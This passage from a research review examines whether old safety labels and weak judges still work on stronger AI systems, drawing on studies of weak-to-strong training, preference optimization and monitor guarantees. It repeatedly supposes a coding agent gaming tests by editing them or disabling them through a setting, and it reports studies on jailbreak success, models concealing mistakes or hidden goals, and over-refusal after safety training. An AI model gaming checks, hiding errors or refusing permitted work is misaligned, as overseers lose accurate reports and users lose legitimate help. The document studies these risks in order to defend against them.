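RAVEN depends on the weak models making different mistakes. If all three pass every changed setting because the tests succeed, the student would learn that mistake in the first step, and no choice of weights could correct it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that different random seeds may not reproduce the variety of human labellers.

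### From one harmlessness dataset to another

Le and colleagues tested coverage expansion more directly, because their student models had no labels from the test distribution. They used three harmlessness datasets: Anthropic Harmless, RAIL, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains the Alpaca models' answers. A weak model with one or two billion parameters labelled part of one dataset, a student with eight billion learned from those labels, and the researchers tested the student on the other two datasets. They did the same with three helpfulness datasets.

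They used three measures:

- Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the labeller's on the dataset they learned from.
- Out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a new dataset.
- Net transfer is the out-of-distribution gain minus any amount by which the student fell below its labeller on the original dataset.

On harmlessness, plainly trained students matched or beat their labellers in all 12 transfers. Students fell below their labellers only under methods meant to improve on plain training. The confidence loss, which had raised PGR so much in the 2023 experiments, left the student below its labeller in 4 of the 12 transfers. SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model picks the label, did so in 7, once by almost 11 points.

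A student can beat its labeller and still be poor, however. These are accuracies on Anthropic Harmless for Llama models, most of which learned from PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller, 1 billion parameters | Correct, PKU-SafeRLHF | 61.6% |
| Student, 8 billion | Labeller's, PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.2% |
| Student with anchoring, 8 billion | Labeller's, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65.0% |
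| Strong model, 8 billion | Correct, PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% |
| Strong model, 8 billion | Correct, Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% |

Correcting every label in PKU-SafeRLHF would have raised the plain student's score by less than one point, while training on correct labels from the test dataset would have raised it by about eight. Across all 24 transfers, including those for helpfulness, plain students scored an average of 6.37 points below strong models trained on correct labels from the test dataset. With correct labels from the original dataset, the gap was still 5.22 points. About four-fifths of the 6.37-point gap therefore came from training on a different dataset, and the rest from the weak labeller's mistakes.

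Le and colleagues propose anchoring as a remedy. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the student's internal representations of an answer move away from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This is meant to preserve general features that training on one dataset would otherwise distort. Anchoring reduced the average gap from 6.37 to 5.45 points, still slightly more than the gap left by plain training on correct labels from the original dataset. On harmlessness, anchored students beat their labellers in all 12 transfers, though in a few cases by less than students trained without anchoring did.

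Anchoring did not repair every case. A Qwen student trained on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its labeller on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the penalty's strength or layer didn't help. A strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also scored below the labeller on Anthropic Helpful, so weak labels alone don't explain the problem.

The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 92.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, higher than the 90.8% scored by the student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Transfer between two datasets can evidently work much better in one direction than in the other, and a developer could test both directions before choosing which old labels to keep.

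The 5.22 points probably overstate the effect of missing labels. The datasets differ in their prompts, writing style and labelling rules, so some apparent errors may reflect disagreement about what is harmful. Le and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. Their experiments and those of Jeon and colleagues vary the dataset but not the capability of the system being judged, so neither measures how much worse a judge becomes when a stronger system writes the answers.

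### What pretraining contributes

The film-review result suggests that the representations a student forms before it sees any labels largely determine how far its learning extends beyond what the labels cover. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this varies with the amount of pretraining. They trained 154 pretraining snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on a weaker model's preference labels for harmlessness and helpfulness, then measured the accuracy of each.

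Students from the earliest snapshots, including about the first 15 for Pythia, did not beat their labellers. Students from later snapshots did, and the improvement then levelled off. For Pythia on harmlessness, the accuracy of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations) accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance, and predicted it better than pretraining loss did.

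Part of that correlation follows from the setup, because the students were linear classifiers on frozen representations and the probe measures roughly the best performance they could reach. The test data also came from the same datasets as the labels, so the experiment tests whether students can overcome wrong labels, and only indirectly whether they learn about behaviour that no label covers. Still, the correlation is consistent with the idea that labels mostly select among concepts the model already has. If so, a judge might learn from labelled cases of edited tests to recognise other familiar ways of cheating, but not an exploit unlike anything in its pretraining data.

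The test-file rule is a spurious correlation, a cue that matches the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) separates the labeller's and student's errors into a part caused by noisy labels and a part caused by such cues. In its model, the student picks up fewer of these cues from the labeller when the two represent them less similarly. This is an argument for choosing a student from a different model family. That choice would not be enough for the coding agent, because nearly every cheat in the weaker agent's record is an edited test, so even correct labels would fit the test-file rule.

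## Does training on a weaker model's examples make a stronger model safe?

Besides using old labels to train a judge, a developer can train the new system directly on the old records, so that its responses are more like those labellers approved. But the new system risks also picking up habits unrelated to the labels.

### Three ways to train

Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, makes a model more likely to produce recorded responses that a labeller approved. In 1,000 attempts, the weaker coding agent fixes the code about 500 times and honestly reports failure about 300 times. A model that copied those 800 approved attempts exactly would fix the code 62.5% of the time and never cheat. But it would report failure the other 37.5% of the time, even on tasks that the stronger agent can solve.

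Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

−ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)]),

where the labeller preferred response A to response B. Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen reference model (usually the same model before this training), and β sets how strongly training ties the two together. DPO raises A's probability relative to B's without needing a separate reward model.

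In online training, the new model learns from a judge's scores of its own responses, usually with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from π₀. The old labels affect the new model only through the judge.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs better data coverage than online training, although researchers have often described the two as equivalent because they derive from the same objective. DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the training data distribution gives a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might produce. Online training needs only partial coverage, meaning coverage of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

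Suppose the reference agent fixes the code half the time and edits the test the other half, and labellers prefer the fix in 90% of comparisons. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when the fix is nine times as likely as the edit. An agent that fixes the code 90% of the time and edits the test 10% of the time meets that condition. So does one that fixes the code 9% of the time, edits the test 1% of the time and changes the setting 90% of the time. Both have the same loss because no recorded pair includes a changed setting.

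Online training can distinguish these two agents even if nobody labels a changed setting, because the second agent would change the setting during training. The reference never does this, so the KL penalty is infinite.

The proof assumes, in DPO's favor, that the scores DPO implies for recorded responses are nearly right. In a simplified version, if each implied score is 0.1 too low and β is 0.1, the recorded responses keep only 1/e (about 37%) of the probability, and the other 63% goes to the changed setting.

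For both DPO and online training, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on recorded responses. For DPO, C is the largest density ratio that any policy could have. For online training, C is the largest ratio among policies within a KL limit of 2R/β, provided that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R.

How much this helps depends on β. If the weaker coding agent is the reference, the global C is 1,000. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. An agent that always changed the setting would have a divergence of 6.9, well within this limit, so C is also 1,000 for online training. Raising β to 20 would reduce C to about 37, but such a strong penalty would keep the agent from improving much.

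The theorem also assumes that the reference model produced the record. A developer who reuses old labels would start from the stronger agent, which already changes the setting in 20% of attempts. A KL penalty would therefore not discourage the agent from continuing, and the old labels would hardly help the reward model discourage this behavior.

Song and colleagues also tested a compromise that adds the KL penalty to DPO, using the model's own unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 rated its summaries better than the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO. The model also stayed closer to its reference model. The method needs no new labels, so a developer could try it with an old set of preferences.

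### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Preference training can also move a model towards responses better than any in the record. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the model scores each by a weighted sum of its features. The record compares only the first two. If labellers prefer the second, training shifts weight to the second feature, which raises the third response's score the most. The model can then become less likely to give either recorded response and more likely to give the third. This is useful if the third response is the best, but harmful if it is a changed setting.

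Preference training can push a model far beyond the examples it is trained on. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model whose answers averaged 5.9 bold headings. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over those with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading.

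The student in their main experiment was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters. They paired answers from two small models and always treated the answer from the larger of the two as better. The baseline was the student's usual preference data, in which GPT-4o ranks answers from much larger models. The researchers also ran six safety tests, three on refusing unsafe requests and three on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

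| Preference data | Average of 11 ability tests | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Larger models, ranked by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Data from the best pairs of small models improved ability as much as the expensive data did. But the more a dataset improved ability, the more it reduced resistance to jailbreaks. This pattern is worrying, though with only four datasets it could be a coincidence.

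Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets shared, rarely brought out useful differences in safety. They also note that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so training the student to prefer Qwen 3B's answers may have made it less safe. That can't explain the Llama result, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, and the student still lost eight points.

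The experiment shows that a weaker model's data can make a stronger model both more capable and less safe. It doesn't show that old safety preferences would fail, because nobody had labelled these pairs for safety. Qwen 3B averaged 57.5 on the ability tests and wasn't really weaker than the student. Qwen 1.5B was clearly weaker, at 45.8, and its pairs produced the smallest gain in ability and almost no loss of safety.

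The paper also proves, for a simple classifier, that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The useful part of this signal is

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²),

where a₁, a₂ and a₀ measure how well the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the correct rule, with 1 being perfect. If the teachers score 0.5 and 0.3, the signal is 0.128 for a student at 0.6 but only 0.020 for a student at 0.95. The same old pairs therefore teach a more capable student less.

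The student improves only if the useful signal also outweighs any overlap between the teachers' errors and the student's. Random errors rarely overlap much when the rule has many dimensions, but language models that learned from similar text may share more of their errors.

### Honesty training with outside mistakes

A model can sometimes learn a more general lesson from examples it didn't produce than from its own. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe training GPT-4.1 on short conversations about factual questions. In each conversation, the model gives an answer, the user asks whether it lied, and the model replies truthfully. For wrong answers, one version used options that GPT-4.1 never chose in ten attempts, and the other used its own mistakes on the same questions.

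The researchers then told each model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on outside mistakes reported a mistake 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, compared with 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes. The first model was also much better at disclosing a hidden goal, such as getting a student's email address while acting as a tutor.

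But training the model on mistakes that weren't its own also taught it to make mistakes. It gave wrong answers to 48% of a set of factual questions that the original model could answer, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. Chaurasia and colleagues consider the method suitable only for auditing a model, not for training one that people will use.

The researchers could not explain why the outside mistakes worked better. One idea was that the model believed its own mistakes, so training on them didn't teach it to confess. But training on mistakes the model made often gave almost the same results as training on mistakes it rarely made.

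The experiment used one model and mostly one random seed. The outside answers were also not a weaker model's recorded behaviour, so the experiment only indirectly supports reusing old records.

### The model's own answers against outside ones

Most of the evidence on safety training favours the model's own answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of seven or eight billion parameters with DPO. Each dataset used the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF but different answers. The researchers then gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o judged the response to be as harmful as possible. These are averages over the six models:

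| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own, chosen by a reward model | Model's own | 14.3% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22.2% |
| Alpaca's, chosen by people | Alpaca's | 25.7% |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 54.8% |
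| Alpaca's, chosen by people | Model's own | 56.5% |

The third row is the closest to reusing a weaker system's labels. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often as with the model's own answers. However, people labelled the Alpaca pairs and a reward model labelled the model's own pairs, so the difference could come from either the answers or the labels. All six models had already trained on 50,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, which may have left less to learn from the Alpaca pairs.

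The last row shows the risk of assuming that an approved Alpaca answer is better than the new model's answer. People had preferred each of those Alpaca answers to another Alpaca answer, but nobody had compared it with the new model's. The resulting labels may be wrong, and using them gave the highest attack success of all.

GPT-4o's answers did almost as badly, so a weak source can't be the main reason. According to Wang and colleagues, the problem is that a model can tell its own answers from others by style, so it could satisfy the preferences without learning anything about harm. A simple classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Matching the length, format or relevance of the paired answers didn't reduce attack success by more than two points.

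The ranking also depends on the measure of success. On a second measure, based on detecting refusal phrases, answers from the pool of 11 models did as well as or better than the model's own answers in all six cases.

Outside answers can also make a model refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. To limit needless refusals, they added about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers. The model refused 15.2% of safe requests in a standard test when those answers came from an outside dataset, but only 5.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote them. A guard model had checked Qwen3-8B's answers but not the outside ones, so some of the improvement may come from the checking. Harmful responses also rose modestly with Qwen3-8B's answers.

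The same study shows a weakness of training a model on its own answers. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful prompts so they could train it on the refusals, but the first attempt produced no usable refusal for 19.88% of the prompts. Dropping those prompts would leave gaps where the model most needs training. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share to 0.20%.

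### Lost reasoning ability

Safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, which researchers call the safety tax. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured it on s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. Training the model to imitate a set of short refusals from an outside source lowered its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%.

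The researchers then had the model rewrite the same refusals in its own words before training it on them. Accuracy was 48.7%, and the model still responded safely to 96.3% of harmful requests, compared with 99.5% after training on the originals. Rewriting prevented about 30 points of the 39-point drop in accuracy, even though the examples still refused the same requests. With another dataset, STAR-1, rewriting added only 3.4 points, so the benefit depends on how much the original text differs from the model's own writing.

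A developer could keep the decisions in a weaker model's approved responses and replace the wording. This would probably help where the old response is still right, but it would not add responses to situations the weaker model never encountered.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separate using a model's own text from training on its current behaviour. They trained five reasoning models in three ways, with prompts from the same dataset. The safety score combines harmful responses and needless refusals, and both columns are averages over the five models:

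| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Imitating a 70-billion-parameter model | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Imitating a fixed set of the model's own safe answers | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Correcting the model's new answers as it writes them | 89.7 | 67.9 |

In the last method, a frozen copy of the model receives an extra safety instruction. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer without that instruction, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the copy's. These probabilities differ most in the first ten or so tokens, which tend to determine whether a model helps or refuses. Training therefore concentrates on those tokens, whereas ordinary imitation gives every token the same weight.

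Switching from outside answers to the model's own raised safety by 11 points, and switching from fixed answers to new ones raised it by another four. The 11-point gain probably overstates the advantage of the model's own text, because Llama Guard had filtered the model's own answers to harmful prompts for safety and also judged harmful responses in the tests.

### Is the judge really weaker?

These results favour training on the stronger model's own behaviour, but someone or something still has to score that behaviour. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade each response to a harmful prompt on four points: whether the reasoning considers safety, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. Another language model wrote guidelines for each prompt, including a list of harmful content to look for.

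The average safety score of a student with seven billion parameters rose from 44.0 to 92.8, and its general ability hardly changed. But the judge, GPT-4o, is far more capable than that student and the other small ones, which had 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, so these results show what a strong judge can do.

The exception is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, which is better than GPT-4o at difficult mathematics. After training, its score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0, and its share of safe answers from 94.6% to 98.8%. This is encouraging, but the grading was much easier than the hardest tasks DeepSeek-R1 can do. GPT-4o was told that each prompt was harmful and was given a list of what to look for. A judge of the coding agent would have to detect, without such help, that a changed setting had disabled the tests.

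A strict judge can also reward too much caution. Without harmless prompts in training, needless refusals rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts reduced them to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used critics that really were weaker. A model with 3.8 billion parameters criticised answers by one with 14 billion, and a model with 1.7 billion criticised one with 4 billion. The critic only has to suggest how to improve the answer, not label it right or wrong. The strong model then revises its answer, and training teaches it to write as if it had received the criticism.

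On an instruction-following test, this raised the larger student's average accuracy from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, the smaller student's accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

However, the training kept a criticism only if the revised answer was correct, so it needed a reliable check of correctness, which the critic could not provide. If the check for the coding agent were "all tests pass", the training would keep a criticism that led the agent to change the setting.

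The criticism itself may also matter less than the chance to revise. In a separate test without training, the larger model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 77.8% of the instruction tasks. This rose to 90.8% with the weak model's criticisms, and was still 88.0% when the researchers selected criticisms that had turned correct answers into wrong ones, where they could find any. On science questions, though, the harmful criticisms removed the whole gain, so the critic's quality mattered there.

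### Old behaviour or weak labels?

Most of the harm in these experiments came from training a model on behaviour that was not its own. Xie and colleagues give the clearest evidence, because rewriting the text prevented most of the damage without changing any decision. But the outside text usually came from more capable models, so the harm comes from unfamiliarity, and text from a weaker model may do more or less damage.

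The experiments provide much less evidence about weak labels, because the judges were mostly strong or had help from a reliable check. The coding agents can still illustrate how the two problems compare. Online training with a KL penalty, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies each action's probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the stronger agent cheats 30% of the time before training, β = 0.5, and an accurate judge scores a fix 1, an honest report of failure 0.5, and either kind of cheating 0.

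| Labels used to train the judge | Mistake the judge makes | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on the stronger agent's attempts | None | 6% |
| Correct labels on the weaker agent's attempts | Scores a changed setting 1, because it learned only to look for edited tests | 25% |
| Weak labels on the stronger agent's attempts | Scores anything that passes the tests 1, and an honest report 0 | 33% |

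With these numbers, missing labels and weak labels each undo most of the benefit of training. Weak labels also reduce honest reports of failure from 10% of attempts to 1.5%.

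## How can one check old labels against a new system?

Before relying on old labels, a developer can run the new system and see whether they still work. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Run the new system on tasks like those it will face in use, and record what it does.
2. Test whether a classifier can tell this behaviour from the old records.
3. Have someone who can judge the new behaviour correctly label a small random sample of it.
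4. Compare the old judge's errors on that sample with its errors on old behaviour.
5. Where they differ, relabel, retrain the judge and repeat.

### How many samples are enough?

A small sample of the new system's outputs will usually reveal any new behaviour that is common. If the stronger coding agent changes a setting in 20% of its attempts, the chance of seeing at least one such change in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.8^20 = 98.8%. The weaker agent does this in about 0.1% of attempts, so the chance is only 63% even in 1,000 attempts. Unlike calculating the effective sample size, this check doesn't require knowing how probable each output is under either system.

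Rare behaviour is much harder to rule out. Suppose 3,000 independent attempts contain no case of some harmful act. The highest rate r consistent with this at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − r)^3000 = 0.05, so r is about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent would still commit the act about 1,000 times in a million tasks. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a case.

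This limit assumes that the attempts are independent and that the labeller recognises every case. Three thousand attempts at the same ten tasks reveal little about other tasks. If the labeller recognises only half the cases, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If no test task gives the agent access to a password, more attempts at those tasks won't reveal that it misuses passwords.

### Replaying old conversations

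Old records can supply realistic tasks even when their labels are out of date. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tests new models on conversations recorded with older ones. They take a random sample of conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools.

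OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with GPT-5.4's real replies to users. The median forecast over this and two earlier releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

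The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real product, which engineers can probably fix. Using old conversations caused smaller errors. When GPT-5.4 answered both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own, its rates of misbehaviour differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

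A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and did no better on average. It beat the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations therefore helps most when behaviour has changed, but a developer can't know in advance whether it has.

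An accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader is right. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so a kind of harm it can't recognise would be missing from both. The method also tests only one reply at a time, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a more persistent model showed failures that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

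### Telling new behaviour from old

A two-sample test trains a classifier to guess which of two sets an example came from. If the classifier does no better than chance on examples it hasn't seen, the test has found no difference between the sets.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used this test on prompts. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers with a pretrained text encoder, then trained a linear classifier to tell their safety-training prompts from those in three safety benchmarks. Its AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998. For two random halves of the training data, it was 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the high scores reflect a real difference between the sets.

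Safety training still worked on these easily distinguished prompts. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, ordinary preference training cut harmful responses from 85% to 23.5%, and a method that gradually introduced harder examples cut them to 9.9%. A classifier can separate two sets of prompts by length or phrasing, but a trained model may still handle both sets well.

Checking how the benchmark differs from the training data is more informative. The researchers also sorted the prompts by type of harm, and types that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the benchmark prompts. After ordinary training, the models responded harmfully to 29.7% of those prompts, compared with 16.5% of the rest.

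A low AUROC doesn't prove that the labels still work, either. A classifier given only which of the four actions a coding agent took could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.70. This is far lower than for the benchmark prompts, yet a judge that recognises only edited tests would misjudge about a fifth of the stronger agent's attempts. If the stronger agent changed the setting in 1% of attempts and otherwise behaved like the weaker one, the best possible AUROC would be below 0.51, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

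In OpenAI's work on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.5 continue recorded GPT-5.4 sessions, with another model imitating the tools. A third model then tried to tell each simulated run from the real one. It picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Yet GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories OpenAI tracked. The third model's task was to detect simulation, so it may have ignored differences in safety.

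### Comparing the judge's errors

The most direct test of an old judge is to compare its verdicts on new behaviour with correct labels. A large failure takes few labels to find. A judge that passes every changed setting misjudges about 20% of the stronger agent's attempts, so 100 labels would reveal about 20 mistakes. Detecting a small change takes many more. If the judge's error rate rose from 8% on old behaviour to 10% on new behaviour, a developer would need about 1,500 fresh labels for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

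The sample has to include behaviour that the judge called safe. Kumar and colleagues checked their own judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 responses it had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. Two people labelled all 200 without knowing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each response. They disagreed with the judge 14 times, and 13 of those were harmful responses it had called safe, so a review of only the flagged responses would have found one mistake.

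The researchers conclude that their reported rates of harm are mild underestimates, but the true rates may be further off than that. In this sample, 13% of the responses the judge passed were harmful. If the same share applied to a model whose responses the judge flags 10% of the time, the true rate of harm would be about 22%. The share is probably lower for a well-trained model, because many of its passed responses are plain refusals, but confirming this would require labels on that model's own responses.

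Relabelling part of the old record is also worthwhile. When Kumar and colleagues ran their judge on PKU-SafeRLHF, it classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe, because annotators had picked the safer of two answers even when both were unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

A developer who trains a system against a judge needs to keep checking the judge during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge, which came from their own company, predicts the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers by four other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. To check it, they compared all 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training with an answer key, which did not influence the training.

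The judge's calibration error (the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual share of correct answers) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same language model. The first judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the model was learning to exploit the judge.

But on problems that the model usually failed, the same judge overestimated the chance that an answer was correct, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the judge with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. In a separate test on programming answers, 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

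The recalibration applies one formula with two parameters to every score, so it can correct general overconfidence but can't reorder the answers. If a judge scores changing a setting above honestly reporting failure, it will still do so after recalibration, and the developer will have to retrain the judge with labels for the new action. Safety also has no answer key, so a trusted labeller would have to do the checking, probably on a random sample.

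### Warnings with a guaranteed miss rate

Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee about how much they will miss. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built one for quadcopters. A person watches flights and stops each one when it becomes unsafe, which produces a set of N error states. The method then works as follows:

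1. For each error state, find the distance to the nearest other error state.
2. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up and ε is the permitted miss rate.
3. During a new flight, raise an alarm whenever the quadcopter's state is within the threshold of any recorded error state.

With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, k is 21. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking, so the alarm catches it with an average probability of at least 21/26, or about 81%. This bound holds for any distribution of errors and any measure of distance, though a poor measure causes more false alarms. In one simulation, the quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights without alarms and in none of 50 flights with them.

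The guarantee holds only if new errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. That distribution depends on the policy flying the quadcopter, so the guarantee no longer applies when the policy changes.

Suppose a developer sets a monitor to miss at most 5% of the weaker coding agent's cheating. Cases of changed settings make up 0.5% of that cheating, so the monitor could miss all of them and still meet the 5% limit. But such cases make up two-thirds of the stronger agent's cheating, so the monitor's miss rate there could be 67% or higher.

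A developer can restore the guarantee by recalculating the threshold from the new system's errors. With N errors, the lowest miss rate the developer can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a 5% miss rate needs at least 19 errors. The stronger agent cheats in 30% of attempts, so about 63 attempts would produce 19 errors. A system that misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts would need about 19,000 attempts.

### Labelling the situations a learner reaches

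If a developer trains the system on the new labels, its behaviour changes again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) that repeats the labelling as a learner changes:

1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a learner to imitate it.
2. Let the learner act, and have the expert label each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
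3. Add these labels to all the earlier ones and retrain.
4. Repeat, then keep the version that does best on a validation test.

This can change how errors grow with the length of a task. Levine and colleagues describe a quadratic bound for a learner trained only on situations the expert encounters. If the penalty at each of T steps is at most 1, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, where ε is the learner's error rate in those situations.

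Now let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If the expert takes over partway through, moving the handover one step later adds at most uε to the expected loss, where u is the most that one mistake can add when the expert acts from then on. Moving the handover from the start to the end takes T steps, so the extra loss is at most uTε. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and u = 5, the first bound is 100 and the second is 0.5.

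DAgger achieves this linear growth, plus a constant, under several assumptions. The expert must label the learner's situations correctly, which a labeller weaker than the system may not manage. A single policy must be able to fit the combined labels well. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds it does nearly as well on average as the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues rely on a strongly convex loss for this, a condition neural networks generally don't meet.

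Mistakes also have to be recoverable, because if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Damaging live data may be such a mistake, so a developer should collect these situations in an isolated copy of the system.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrowed the gap between the two approaches. It proves that imitation from a fixed record can also achieve linear growth if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving recorded actions a low probability. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same rule at every step. Without further assumptions, labelling the situations the learner itself reaches can't improve on this in the worst case, though Foster and colleagues think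 it probably helps in practice.

That theorem applies to copying the system that produced the record, so a developer who wants the stronger coding agent to do more than the weaker one can't rely on it. The stronger agent will reach situations that aren't in the record. Labels from those situations cover only what the agent has done so far, and the lie detectors trained on models' own lies remained weak on new types of lie. Once the agent has learned to leave the setting alone, it may start using the password, so the developer needs some new labels after each substantial round of training.
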